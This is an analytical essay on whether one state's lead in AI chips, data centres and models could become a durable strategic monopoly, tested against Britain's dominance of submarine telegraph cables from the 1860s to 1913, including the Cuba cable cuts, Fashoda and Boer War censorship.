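# Could One State's Lead in AI Infrastructure Become a Durable Strategic Monopoly? A Test Against Britain's Telegraph Cables

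## What a strategic monopoly would be, and why telegraph cables are a test of it

A strategic monopoly is sole control of a capability so important that its holder can set terms for other states. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the phrase refers to a possible future in which one country, most often the United States, holds so many of the world's AI chips, data centres and leading models that no rival can undo its position. Some strategists and company leaders think such a lead could become permanent, while their critics think it would last only months.

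Neither side has a completed example from AI, but telegraphy provides an older one. *Digital Chokepoints* (Porcellacchia, Trebesch and Wache, 2026), a study of undersea cables since 1850, dates British dominance of the international network from the 1860s and American dominance from 1945. For most of the time between those dates, Britain had a cable hegemony, meaning that it owned and controlled most of the world's submarine telegraph cables. Its rivals had decades to break that control and good reasons to try, so their successes and failures test whether such a lead can be undone.

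### A lead, dominance, a monopoly and a durable monopoly

Arguments about AI competition often confuse a lead, dominance, a monopoly and a durable monopoly. A country has a lead when it is ahead, whether by a few months of model quality or a few million chips. It has dominance when it holds most of something, so that others usually end up relying on it. It has a monopoly only when others have nowhere else to go. A monopoly is durable if it lasts for a decade or more while capable rivals are trying to end it. The condition about rivals matters because a monopoly that nobody challenges may last for years without showing that it could survive a challenge.

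By this standard, Britain was dominant for most of the period but only sometimes had a monopoly. More than half of international telegraph traffic passed through British-controlled cables, according to Porcellacchia and colleagues. Britain's control could be greater against a particular enemy. When it cut Germany's overseas cables in 1914, Germany lost most of its intercontinental communications for the rest of the war. A worldwide share is therefore a poor measure of monopoly power, because it can stay well below 100% even when one country has hardly any other route in wartime.

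Some AI strategists expect a decisive strategic advantage, which goes beyond a durable monopoly. It is a lead large enough to overcome all opposition, including nuclear deterrence. Britain's telegraph cables never gave it anything like that.

### What AI infrastructure consists of

AI infrastructure means the chips, chip factories, data centres, power supply, networks and cloud services that firms use to train and run AI models. Specialised chips do the arithmetic, and their combined processing capacity is called compute. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single H100 chip from the American designer Nvidia. AI chips come from a small number of very expensive factories and need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that few firms can make.

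Data centres hold thousands of chips and draw enormous amounts of power. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites an OpenAI estimate that a single five-gigawatt centre could cost $100 billion. Fibre-optic lines, including about 500 submarine cables, carry data between the centres and their users. Cloud companies rent out access to this infrastructure, so a customer in another country can train or run a model without owning any chips.

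Models are the layer above all this, and they are easier to copy. A model is a large file of trained parameters, and whoever has the file can copy it. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. A rival can also train its own model on the leader's outputs, which engineers call distillation. A chip factory can't be copied in these ways. People who disagree about whether an AI lead can last are often thinking of different layers.

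### The lock-in claim and the case against it

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the claim, which it calls the dominance doctrine, as a chain of steps. AI systems become able to do most AI research, so the leader's advantage starts to grow by itself (recursive self-improvement). The leader applies its systems to weapons, defences and industry, and gains a decisive strategic advantage. It then uses that advantage to stop every other AI programme, by threat or by force. In a milder version, a coalition of democracies wins the race and offers its rivals a non-proliferation deal that they are too weak to refuse. The doctrine assumes that the builders of such a system can keep it under control.

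Amadori and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors that a state with a strategic monopoly through AI "could reshape world affairs on its own terms". Hendrycks and his co-authors regard a government project to win such a monopoly as destabilising.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest military case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He draws a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting, with 292 dead on its own side. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could give a similar advantage, because automated researchers would compress decades of military development into a few years.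 If progress were fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough. In his view, nuclear weapons would not protect the state that was behind, because better sensors would find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones would reach its launchers.

He does not think the United States has secured such a lead. He argues that China could compete by building power and data centres faster and by stealing the key algorithms. He claims that a country will win if it holds the lead through the critical period, but that holding it will be hard.

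Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that if China cannot get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies will have the most powerful models, at least for a time. In a passage in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, he called it "unclear" whether that situation would last, but said a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Anthropic was less careful in a pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues, predicting that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Because the deck was meant to raise money and concerns companies rather than states, it is mainly evidence of ambition.

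By contrast, Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks this belief, which he calls the "durable lead assumption", is false. He is criticising the argument that governments should drop AI safety rules to win the race, which makes sense only if the winner stays ahead. Supporters of that argument give three reasons to expect a lasting lead: few rivals can afford multibillion-dollar data centres, export controls keep the best chips from rivals, and customers find it costly to switch once they have built a model into their work.

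Abiri answers with measurements from Stanford's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes between pairs of answers, the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the gap fell during 2024 from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6. Yet the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity, and drew $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion. The leader's advances spread abroad through cheaper methods, open publication and researchers who changed jobs. Abiri concludes that advantages in AI last months rather than decades.

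These figures are good evidence about models but much weaker evidence about infrastructure. A test like MATH has a maximum score, so once both countries' models approach it, the gap in scores has to shrink, whether or not the underlying difference has shrunk. Two countries could also have nearly equal models while one can run ten times as many copies as the other.

The proponents largely accept that the gap is narrow. In a post setting out two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic accepts that Chinese laboratories have built models close to American ones, and attributes this to their talent, loopholes in the export controls, and large-scale distillation. Tighter controls would widen the gap if that explanation is right, but would mostly spur Chinese firms to use their resources more efficiently if Abiri is right.

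Abiri and Aschenbrenner also disagree about how long a lead needs to last. Abiri accepts that giving up safety rules for one year of superiority might be rational if that year brought decisive benefits, but he doubts that it would. Aschenbrenner thinks a year could be more than enough. Cable history provides evidence about how long leads last, but little about how much a superintelligent system could accomplish in a year.

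### Two ways to use a network

A lead is of little use to a state that cannot turn it into power over others. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how a state might do so. Traffic in a network tends to concentrate in a few hubs, because newcomers prefer to connect to points that already have many connections and many services become more useful as more people join. SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange international payments, grew from about 500 firms in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions by 2016. Nobody designed it for coercion, but a state with authority over a hub can use it to put pressure on others. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage that such a position gives.

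Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can use the hub. One is interception, or reading what passes through it, which they call the "panopticon effect". The other is exclusion, or shutting others out of it, which they call the "chokepoint effect". The United States has used SWIFT for both. According to Lawfare, it traced terrorist funding through SWIFT data after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 it joined Europe in forcing SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks.

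Besides owning the hub, a state needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the firms that run the hub. Farrell and Newman wrote in 2019 that the United States could intercept internet traffic but had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off from the internet.

The two levers, interception and exclusion, also differ in reach. Porcellacchia and colleagues estimate that roughly 70% of today's global data flows cross at least one American-owned cable, which exposes most of the world to interception. When they simulate an American cable embargo with 2023 data, the largest losses fall on Central and South America, where other cables are scarcest. Exclusion hurts only those who lack alternatives. A chokepoint is therefore a part of a network that others depend on, that one party controls and that is hard to replace.

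Chips fit this theory only partly, because a seller can refuse the next shipment but ordinarily cannot see what a buyer does with the last one. Cloud services fit it better, since the customer stays connected. Farrell and Newman expect lopsided networks to reinforce themselves over the short to medium term, but allow that the networks may change later. They mention as a precedent Britain's near monopoly of the communications behind international trade before 1914, and note that Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

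### Why cables, and where the comparison may fail

Reddy's short essay on concentrated power compares British cables directly with frontier AI. Both need huge spending before they earn anything, and both depend on inputs that few can supply, which for cables were landing rights, relay stations, and the capacity to lay and repair lines. Both matter in war as well as in trade. The leader in either can apply pressure quietly through prices, routing and access, without signing or breaking a treaty. Britain was also far ahead of other states in cables, as the United States now is in compute.

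Reddy also lists network effects among the shared features, but the likeness is weaker here. A telegraph network gains value with every town it reaches, while a data centre works just as well without foreign users. A rival that can build its own data centres therefore gives up less by not connecting to the leader's.

Two other differences are more fundamental. The boldest AI forecasts assume that AI systems will improve their successors, which cables could not do. AI is also changing much faster. A typical transatlantic cable of the 1890s carried about 40 words a minute, and the basic principles of subsea cables have hardly changed in 150 years. In AI, Abiri reports, the price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in under two years. Such rapid change might help a leader pull away, or it might make an expensive lead worthless.

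Another problem is that the test rests on one case. Britain's long hold on the cables is enough to show that a lead in communications infrastructure can outlast determined rivals for decades, but not how often that happens. Cables come to mind because they resemble AI and because their outcome is known, so the case was not picked at random. It helps a little that Britain faced several separate contests, with different rivals in peace and war. It also helps that Porcellacchia and colleagues find one of the case's patterns, a rise in cable building when geopolitical tension rises, across their whole dataset from 1850 to 2025.

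### The cable era in outline

- 1850: The first international submarine telegraph cable links England and France.
- 1866: After several failures, the first permanent transatlantic cable starts work on 27 July. Over the next 40 years all the major countries join the network.
- 1898: The United States cuts Spain's cables to Cuba during the Spanish-American War. In the years that follow, France, Germany and the United States expand their own networks, often along routes where Britain already has plenty of capacity.
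- 1914: Britain cuts Germany's overseas cables at the start of the First World War.
- 1920s and 1930s: Long-distance radio gives other countries a way round the cables.
- 1945: The United States replaces Britain as the dominant power in international telecommunications.

### Six questions to ask of cables and of AI

1. How hard is the asset to copy? A rival that attempts duplication, meaning its own version of the leader's infrastructure, does not have to match the leader. It needs enough capacity to refuse the leader's terms.

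2. Who controls its inputs? A country can own most of the finished network and still depend on a foreign supplier for a part that it cannot make.

3. Can the leader exclude others without driving them away? Each refusal of service hurts the target, and it also warns every other customer to look for an alternative.

4. Can rivals hit back? They may cut or sabotage the infrastructure itself, or withhold something the leader needs.

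5. How soon does a substitute or a leak of knowledge arrive? Substitution replaces the infrastructure with a different technology that does the same job, as radio did for some cable traffic. Diffusion spreads the leader's knowledge, methods and models, and can erode a lead even while the infrastructure stays in the leader's hands.

6. Does the lead feed itself? A busy cable network earned money for more cables and attracted more traffic. AI might do something stronger, by producing better AI. If that effect were large enough, a leader could do badly on several of the other questions and still pull away.

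## How Britain came to carry most of the world's telegraph traffic

Britain's lead in ocean telegraphy began with ten years of expensive failures. In 1856 British and American promoters founded the Atlantic Telegraph Company to lay a cable from Ireland to Newfoundland. The first cable was lost at sea in 1857, after about 380 miles had been laid. Two more attempts followed in 1858. The second worked long enough for Queen Victoria and President Buchanan to exchange congratulations, but failed within about a month. The makers had rushed the cable and tested it badly, and operators had then damaged it with jolts of current. The company had lost £460,000, and *Submarine Telegraph Companies* (Harris, 2024) traces what became of its shareholders' money.

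An even more expensive cable to India, through the Red Sea, failed next. A joint committee of the Board of Trade and the Atlantic company reviewed every submarine cable laid by then and found that little more than 3,000 of the 11,364 miles worked.

Long cables also delayed and smeared sharp electrical pulses, a problem overhead wires did not have. If an operator signalled too fast, the pulses ran together. The delay grew with the square of the cable's length, so doubling the length quadrupled the delay. Hunt, in *To Rule the Waves*, argues that this problem gave Britain a lead in electrical science, because German, French and American engineers had no long cables and never had to face it. British physicists and engineers worked out standard electrical units, including the ohm, partly so that cable makers could test their cables and find faults.

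A fourth attempt to cross the Atlantic failed in 1865. By then *The Economist* was advising its readers to invest in a different company, which would have to pay dividends on the cost of one cable, while the old Atlantic company had to pay them on the cost of three. The promoters reached the same conclusion and set up the Anglo-American Telegraph Company, which opened a lasting cable in July 1866. The crew of the ship that laid it also recovered and completed the 1865 cable. Harris calculates that Anglo-American could expect 25% a year on its capital under its agreements. When the two companies merged, holders of the original Atlantic stock received £16 of the new stock for every £100 they held.

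The company that went first did badly, but one that started ten years later with the same engineers and contractors did very well. Britain's gain from going first was the people and firms in London who knew how to build telegraph cables.

### Insulation, factories and ships

A submarine cable was a copper wire inside a waterproof sleeve, with iron wire around it for strength. The sleeve was made of gutta-percha, a latex that softens when warm, hardens in cold water and, unlike rubber, does not turn brittle there. It came from trees in the Malay Peninsula, Borneo, Sumatra and the islands between them, and nobody then knew of a better undersea insulator. By the end of the century, British cables used almost no other insulator, according to *Around the Wire* (Sanzo, 2023).

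Choo's (2026) *Supplying and sustaining the nervous system of the world (c.1850 to 1939)* shows that Britain and the Netherlands had no monopoly of gutta-percha until about 1900, although other powers believed that the two countries' colonies gave them one. European rule hardly reached beyond the ports. Local rulers and merchants controlled the forests, the labour and the knowledge of which trees to cut. In the 1840s Daeng Ibrahim, the most powerful man in the sultanate of Johor, declared a royal monopoly of gutta-percha and forcibly moved whole communities to search for it. The trade destroyed an estimated 88 million trees. The British colonial government did not restrict felling and exports in the Malay Peninsula until 1900.

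Britain's hold came mainly from the next step, processing. The Gutta Percha Company of London had a machine for pressing the latex onto wire, and most early cable makers bought this insulated core from the company. In 1864 it merged with the cable maker Glass, Elliot to form the Telegraph Construction and Maintenance Company, or Telcon. Competitors now had to buy their most important part from a rival. As a result, Siemens Brothers, the London branch of the German firm, lost interest in submarine cables for a time, according to *British Submarine Cable Manufacturing Companies*, on the website History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications. Two other firms avoided buying from Telcon by using rubber or making their own core, but they were also in or near London, so their success did not weaken Britain's hold.

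Until the 1890s almost all the world's submarine cable came from factories on the banks of the Thames, as Müller and Tworek write in *'The telegraph and the bank'*. Many countries had to import their cables, often along with the technicians to lay them and the operators to work them.

Laying cable required special ships, which the early contractors did not have. In 1855 the *Dutchman*, a hired merchant ship with poor brakes on its cable gear, ran out of cable between Sardinia and Algeria. The crew held on to the end for five days while waiting for more cable, but it broke. The *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of its time, could carry a whole Atlantic cable, and Telcon used it to lay all of its Atlantic cables from 1865 to 1874. Siemens Brothers then designed the *Faraday* specifically to lay cable, and later cable ships copied many of its features.

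### London's money and Pender's companies

Government policy pushed private money into submarine cables, more or less by accident. In 1868 Parliament decided to nationalise Britain's inland telegraph lines. According to Müller, in *Beyond the Means of 99 Percent of the Population*, the purchase gave about £8 million to investors who already understood telegraphy, and submarine cables were the obvious place to invest it.

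Between 1868 and 1870 John Pender, a Manchester merchant and Telcon's first chairman, and his associates registered four companies for the route to India and its branches, each with its own section and its own shareholders. The company for the section from Suez to Bombay raised £1.2 million, about £380,000 of it from a dozen or so of Pender's friends. Telcon, which built the cable, took £460,000 of its £1 million price in shares and so carried part of the risk. Harris thinks Pender divided the route so that a broken cable in one sea could not bankrupt the other companies, though he has found no direct evidence of Pender's motives. That reason no longer applied once the cables worked, and in 1872 the four companies merged into the Eastern Telegraph Company. A year later Pender combined the lines beyond India in the same way.

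The resulting group, the Eastern and Associated Telegraph Companies, also grew by buying other companies and their lines. It took over a struggling company on the west coast of South America in 1877, a Black Sea company for £74,000 in 1878, and a rival's West African lines in 1889. Estimates of its size vary, probably because historians count different associated companies. Harris puts its share of the world's cable length at nearly 46% in 1892, and Müller puts it at about a third around 1900.

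A company also needed permission to bring its cable ashore. Some governments sold this as an exclusive right. Portugal and Brazil, for example, gave a company founded by Pender's associates a 20-year monopoly on the line between them. Müller explains that governments disliked having another state's cable on their soil and preferred private companies as neutral carriers. This helped the British firms, which were private but kept their headquarters in London. In 1898 private companies owned almost 90% of the world's long-distance cable.

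The empire gave Britain places to put relay stations. The delay in a cable grew with the square of its length, so dividing a route in half with a relay station let each half carry signals about four times as fast as a single cable over the whole distance. On the way to India, Britain held Gibraltar, Malta and Aden at useful intervals, though the line also depended on places it did not own, landing in Portugal and crossing Egypt by land. Colonies also brought customers, and where there were too few, the government sometimes subsidized the line. A line to the West African colonies, for example, received £19,000 a year.

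### How a telegram travelled and what it cost

A London merchant sending a telegram to Bombay in the 1870s handed the message to a clerk, who counted the words and took one payment for the whole journey. An inland line carried the message to Porthcurno in Cornwall, where the cable began, and operators along the way relayed it. News from Bombay took 145 days to reach London in 1820. Steamers had cut that to 26 days by 1860, and by 1870 it took three days.

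The sender paid for every network the message crossed. In 1867, a ten-word message from London cost £5 to New York and £6.67 to Austin, Texas, because of American landline charges and taxes. When the Atlantic cable opened in 1866, the minimum charge was £20 for twenty words, or £1 a word. The rate fell to four shillings (£0.20) a word by 1872 and one shilling (£0.05) by 1888, and stayed there until after the First World War.

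At such prices, the definition of a word mattered. In 1875 the International Telegraph Union (ITU), through which governments agreed on common rules, limited a word to fifteen characters in telegrams within Europe and ten in those going further. "Responsibility" therefore counted as one word in a telegram to Paris and two in one to New York. To send fewer words, businesses bought codebooks in which one word stood for a whole phrase.

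A large network attracted traffic because a cable was of little use without connections beyond its two ends. A newcomer with one cable had to persuade other companies to carry its messages onward, and then share the fee with them. The Eastern group could take a telegram from Cornwall to Australia almost entirely on its own system. Smaller companies usually found it better to connect to such a system than to compete with it. For example, the Danish Great Northern Telegraph Company, whose line reached China through Russia, connected with the Eastern group's cables at Shanghai and shared the Chinese and Japanese business with the group.

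Costs also favoured established companies. A cable cost roughly £2 million, almost all of it spent before the first message, while each additional telegram cost very little to send. An established company could therefore cut its prices so far that a newcomer would never recover its investment. Julius Reuter, founder of the news agency, helped launch a French Atlantic cable in 1868 to get cheaper rates. Soon after the cable opened, his company had to accept a working agreement with Anglo-American.

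The companies used this position to keep prices high. James Anderson, who spoke for the Eastern group, insisted that a few expensive messages paid better than many cheap ones. On the Atlantic, however, total receipts rose when a price war in the early 1880s cut the rate from three shillings to two. Most of that increase should have been profit, since the cables had already been paid for. But low prices might also have filled the cables and created demand for more, and the companies had little reason to test whether they would.

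### How large the lead was

Porcellacchia and colleagues have tried to measure the British lead with GlobeTel, a database of every known international submarine cable since 1850. It lists 1,773 cable systems, which have 544 owners and a combined length of 2.7 million kilometres. Of them, 1,054 belong to the telegraph era, before 1950. The database records when each cable opened and closed, where it landed, who built and owned it and, where possible, what it cost and how much it could carry.

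The main source for the telegraph era is a series of cable censuses that the ITU took about every five years from 1877. The researchers add information from a free website on cable history, an American government list of telephone cables, and two commercial sources for modern cables. They coded each source separately, and where sources disagreed about a cable, they decided which to believe for that cable.

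The gaps are mostly in ownership shares, costs, capacity and closing dates. When a cable disappears from the records, the researchers assume it kept working for another 25 years unless there is evidence otherwise. This could overstate Britain's position because it had the oldest network, but the regular censuses limit the error.

An estimated 65% or so of the world's telegraph messages in 1900 travelled over British-controlled cables. This figure is not a count of telegrams, and it is given without a range. Estimates for other years and regions are planned. If the figure uses the same definition as the source's estimate for modern traffic, it includes any message that crossed a British cable somewhere on its route, even if other companies carried it most of the way. In that case, it is a better measure of what Britain could read or stop than of what its companies earned, and about a third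 of messages never touched a British cable.

### The North Atlantic, where the monopoly was weakest

Britain's position was much weaker between Europe and North America than on the route to India. Anglo-American began with a monopoly on the Atlantic route, but two American companies, Western Union and the Commercial Cable Company, broke into the market in the 1880s. By 1900 four companies owned thirteen transatlantic cables. Headrick and Griset (2001), in *Submarine Telegraph Cables*, also count German and French firms among the competitors. They find that the Eastern group kept its dominance elsewhere until the 1920s.

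The Atlantic was the richest telegraph market in the world. Its cables carried as many as 10,000 messages a day in 1900, a rate of more than 3.5 million a year. The entire Eastern group, whose cables ran from Brazil to Australia, carried about two million. A newcomer on the Atlantic could hope to win enough business to pay for a cable. It could also lay that cable in one long stretch between friendly shores, without having to land it in a string of foreign colonies.

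The American challengers also brought their own customers. Jay Gould controlled landlines in the United States and James Gordon Bennett owned newspapers, and both laid Atlantic cables to help those businesses. Gould could reach American towns without Anglo-American's permission, which removed much of the larger network's usual advantage.

Competition was limited, however. The rate stopped falling at a shilling a word in 1888, and the companies preferred agreements to price wars. An American share in a cartel made little difference to the price merchants paid, but it was more useful to the United States government because British companies no longer owned every cable to Europe.

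### Which advantages of going first lasted

Porcellacchia and colleagues attribute Britain's early lead to a first-mover advantage and good access to credit. In their 1988 article *First-Mover Advantages*, Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery identified three sources of such an advantage. A pioneer may gain a technological lead through experience or patents. It may pre-empt scarce assets by taking the best inputs and locations, or by building so much capacity that nobody else can enter at a profit. Its customers may also face switching costs, meaning that changing supplier would be expensive or troublesome. Latecomers have advantages too, because they can learn from the pioneer's mistakes without paying for them, as the shareholders of Anglo-American did.

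Britain's technological lead was large until the 1890s, but around 1900 German and French firms were "fully competitive" in the cable business, according to Müller. Telcon still made the great majority of the world's cables in 1931, but by then a rival state could buy elsewhere. The Eastern group held its routes for two decades after the German and French firms caught up, so a technological lead can't have protected them.

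Switching costs explain even less. If another company served the route, a merchant in London could send his next telegram through it, and his codebook did not tie him to a particular cable. Most customers on the eastern routes stayed with the same company because they had no alternative.

Pre-emption explains much more. Pender's companies held the landing concessions, and on many routes they had already built about as many cables as the traffic could support. They could also buy off a challenger. In the early 1870s Hooper's, a London cable maker, planned its own Atlantic line and launched a ship to lay it, second in size only to the *Great Eastern*. Telcon, which held many Anglo-American shares, offered Hooper's its South American concessions if it would drop the plan. Hooper's agreed, and in 1873 the cable it had made for the Atlantic line was instead laid off the coast of Brazil.

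Britain's early start only partly explains its near monopoly. Headrick and Griset attribute it to more advanced industry, a wealthier capital market, and a merchant fleet and empire that provided customers, none of which depended on starting early. If Britain had laid its first ocean cable in 1875, it would still have had the most ships, capital and colonies to connect, and might well have caught up. A small country that succeeded in 1866 would have found it much harder to stay ahead. Starting early seems to have let Britain use its existing strength to gain concessions and cables that rivals found hard to displace, even after they had caught up in industry.

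### The All Red Line

In 1902 a cable from the west coast of Canada to Australia and New Zealand completed the All Red Line, a ring of cables around the world that touched land only in British territory, which maps usually showed in red. The governments concerned paid for the Pacific section, which no private company had been willing to lay. Anderson, the managing director of the Eastern, had refused to build where there was "not even a sandbank on which to catch fish". Britain's Pacific Cable Act of 1901 allowed up to £2 million for the section, about the usual price of an ocean cable.

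Britain could already reach Australia through India, on a route that the Eastern group controlled completely. But that route crossed Egypt by land and passed through the Dutch island of Java. British officials had worried since the 1860s about lines through other countries' territory, which a hostile government could close in a crisis. A ring also gave every message a second route, so an enemy would have to cut the ring in two places to isolate a colony. Strategists wanted the new cable for this duplication, even if it carried few messages in peacetime.

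Others wanted the Pacific cable for different reasons. Its main promoter, the Canadian engineer Sandford Fleming, hoped to open up trade across the Pacific, and he and other reformers saw state ownership as a way to break the private companies' hold on prices. They were trying to weaken a monopoly that strategists in London found useful. British governments and cable companies sometimes wanted different things, so a foreign observer who assumed they would always act together would have overestimated the power of both.

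The ring also made it safer for Britain to attack other countries' cables, because it could still send messages if they retaliated. In 1904, two years after the ring was completed, an official memorandum set out plans for destroying an enemy's cables in wartime. By then, France, Germany and the United States were building their own lines.

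## How denial of cable service drove rivals to build their own, 1898 to 1913

France, Germany and the United States began to build cables in earnest after states used telegraph lines against one another three times in 1898 and 1899. The United States cut Spain off from Cuba. Britain kept a French expedition on the Nile from using the only telegraph line in the area. Britain then censored the cables to southern Africa during the Boer War, which interfered with messages between neutral governments and their colonies. The historian Daniel Headrick argued that the cable cutting and the censorship showed other countries how much they depended on British goodwill, and that France and Germany hurried to build their own networks in response. If he is right, excluding rivals leads them to depend less on the leader, which makes exclusion less effective.

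### The cuts around Cuba

Spain's commanders in the Caribbean relied on cables for news and orders. Admiral Cervera, bringing a squadron from Spain, learned by cable that an American force had attacked San Juan in Puerto Rico, and steered elsewhere. American naval planners had recognised that these cables were important by 1896, two years before the war. Once the war began, American ships dragged grapnels across the seabed to hook the cables, haul them up and cut them. The work was slow and sometimes failed. Off Santiago, ships dragged fourteen times for two cables along the Cuban coast and caught neither.

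Porcellacchia and colleagues have verified 19 attempted or successful cable cuts during the war. The Americans could censor the cable from Cuba to Florida where it came ashore at Key West, so they did not need to cut it. The cuts and censorship separated Cuba and Puerto Rico from Madrid, and Spain lost much of its control over its forces there. An American naval officer later attributed the victory mostly to "coal and cables." That probably overstates the role of cables, since the American navy also destroyed two Spanish squadrons.

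The United States had the same weakness it had exploited. The war gave it new territory across the Pacific, but the main cable from the Philippines belonged to Britain's Eastern group and ran to Hong Kong, a British colony.

### One telegraph line at Fashoda

Later in 1898, British and French forces met at Fashoda, on the Upper Nile in what is now South Sudan, where both countries claimed territory. General Kitchener, the British commander, had a telegraph line from Omdurman through Khartoum and Cairo to London. Marchand, who led the French expedition, had no line of his own, and the British would not let him use theirs, so his reports had to go by courier.

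This gave Britain some control over what the French government knew about its own men. According to Headrick, Kitchener sent selectively bad news about the French position. French officials came to believe, wrongly, that Marchand was in serious difficulty, and this contributed to the government's decision to back down. It is hard to say how much, because Marchand had a small party and Kitchener had an army within reach, so France might well have withdrawn even with perfect information. But French officials now had a recent example of how depending on a British line could hurt them.

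### The censor at Aden

In October 1899 Britain went to war with two Boer republics in southern Africa, the Transvaal and the Orange Free State. It began to censor, reroute and block telegrams to and from the region, mainly to suppress independent reporting of the war and to disrupt contact between the Boers and their sympathisers in Europe.

On 2 February 1900, Hanbury, the Financial Secretary to the Treasury, told Parliament that Britain had suspended all telegrams in code or cipher and that every other telegram had to pass a censor at Aden or Cape Town (Hansard, 1900). The rules covered French Madagascar, German East Africa and Portuguese Mozambique as well as the Boer republics and Britain's own colonies. Porcellacchia and colleagues describe a wider ban, which also covered telegrams in foreign languages and forced them to go through London for approval. Hanbury did not mention languages,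 so this may have been the censors' practice rather than a published rule.

Without their codebooks, merchants had to send longer, more expensive messages even if they had nothing to hide. Governments used ciphers for secrecy, so under these rules Berlin could not telegraph secretly to its own officials in East Africa, although Germany was not at war with anyone there.

Britain's controls were legal under the international telegraph convention of 1875, which let any government stop private telegrams that seemed dangerous to its security. A government could also suspend service on particular lines for as long as it thought necessary, provided it told the other members. Journal télégraphique (1900), a periodical published by the telegraph union's office in Berne, called the British controls entirely legitimate but reported that they had hampered trade and, apparently, official contact between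 European states and their distant colonies. Newspapers in Germany, France, Italy and Russia were discussing what to do. The journal remarked that the public seemed to have suddenly discovered that most of the cables belonged to British companies.

European governments formally protested, and Britain soon lifted some of its restrictions. By 26 March 1900, it was again allowing code messages to foreign territories such as Lourenço Marques in Mozambique, while still refusing them to its own South African colonies (Hansard, 1900). An MP complained that the colonies resented this. At least some foreigners had therefore lost the use of codes for less than six months, but their governments kept building cables for more than a decade.

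The Boer War censorship hurt bystanders, whereas the American cuts and the refusal at Fashoda had mainly hurt the opponent. It showed those bystanders that Britain could interrupt their business because of a quarrel with somebody else, even if they were on friendly terms with Britain.

### Neutral cables or rival cables

The European press proposed two remedies. One was to make the world's submarine cables permanently neutral, so that no state could interfere with them. But the 1884 convention on protecting cables expressly left states at war free to do as they liked, and Britain's delegates had added that in wartime a state could treat cables as though the convention did not exist. Several countries had signed only because of this freedom, so the Journal télégraphique saw no hope of changing it.

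The remaining remedy was to build lines that did not land on British territory. The journal thought French and German companies could build them, since both countries now had cable factories. It was less sure that they should, because a new cable without enough traffic would need heavy government subsidies. It advised governments to consider whether independence was worth the expense before committing.

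### Germany, France and the United States respond

In November 1899, a month after the Boer War began, the German government asked the parliament, the Reichstag, for credits to build a cable network. A new state-backed company, the Deutsch-Atlantische Telegraphengesellschaft, opened a cable from Emden to New York in 1900. That October, the postal minister, Victor von Podbielski, wrote to the chancellor about plans for a "worldwide German cable network" that would free Germany from dependence on Britain. Several other companies with links to the state followed.

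The Germans also wanted to make and maintain their own cables. They had just launched their first cable ship, the *Podbielski*, and were building a cable factory at Nordenham, near the mouth of the Weser. The Journal télégraphique expected the factory to open in the spring of 1900 and eventually to make a whole Atlantic cable in about 100 days. It probably came too late to make the first cable to New York, but it would make Germany less dependent on foreign suppliers for later ones.

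In 1899 the French Chamber of Deputies considered a resolution calling it "necessary for a great country like France to have independent national telegraphic communications". The ministers of war, the navy and the colonies supported it, and the state paid for much of the building that followed. The campaign also had business supporters. Lemire (1900), in *La Défense nationale*, presented cables as a matter of national defence, with maps of the existing network and of planned French lines. He was vice-president of the colonial group in a body of foreign-trade advisers, whose members presumably also wanted better connections for commercial reasons.

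The United States had less reason to complain about Britain, but it had just acquired Hawaii, Guam and the Philippines. President McKinley asked Congress for a Pacific cable in his *Message relative to cable communication between United States and Pacific islands* of 10 February 1899. He wanted it "wholly under the control of the United States", in peace and in war. The likely reasons were the new territories and America's own cable cutting. The censorship at Aden can't have prompted the request, because the Boer War was still eight months away. The Commercial Pacific Cable Company built the line a few years later.

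### Testing the claim against the cable record

Porcellacchia and colleagues used their GlobeTel database to test Headrick's argument, which they call the decoupling hypothesis. They added up the new cable that owners outside Britain brought into service each year from 1885 to 1913. The yearly total was small and irregular before 1899, then rose quickly and stayed high for about ten years. Germany, which had laid almost no submarine cable before, expanded rapidly, and France and the United States also built much more.

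They classed a route as British-dominated if British owners held more than two thirds of all the cable laid there by 1897. After 1898, a growing share of the rivals' new cable was laid on these routes. This suggests a political motive, because a company interested only in profit would usually have avoided an established competitor's routes, while a government that wanted to stop depending on Britain had a reason to build there anyway. Construction on completely new routes also increased, mainly because of American cables across the Pacific.

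But British-dominated corridors may also have been busy ones, and growing trade could have attracted new cables whatever the state of politics. To separate commercial motives from security motives, the researchers ran regressions on cables built from 1850 to 2025. A regression estimates how one quantity varies with another while holding other measured factors fixed. They used a type called Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood, which suits data with many zeros, such as years in which nobody laid a cable in a given corridor. In simplified form, the relationship is:

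new cable = exp(a × traffic + b × threats + c × existing cable + d × trade openness + corridor level + corridor trend)

New cable is the number of kilometres of cable that entered service in one corridor in one year. Threats is the number of disputes worldwide in which one state threatened or displayed force against another, averaged over five years to allow for the delay between a crisis and a finished cable. Traffic, on a logarithmic scale, measures market size, and existing cable measures how crowded the corridor already is. Trade openness is world trade as a share of world output. The corridor level accounts for permanent differences in building costs, and the corridor trend for steady growth or decline. The main estimates exclude the years of the two world wars.

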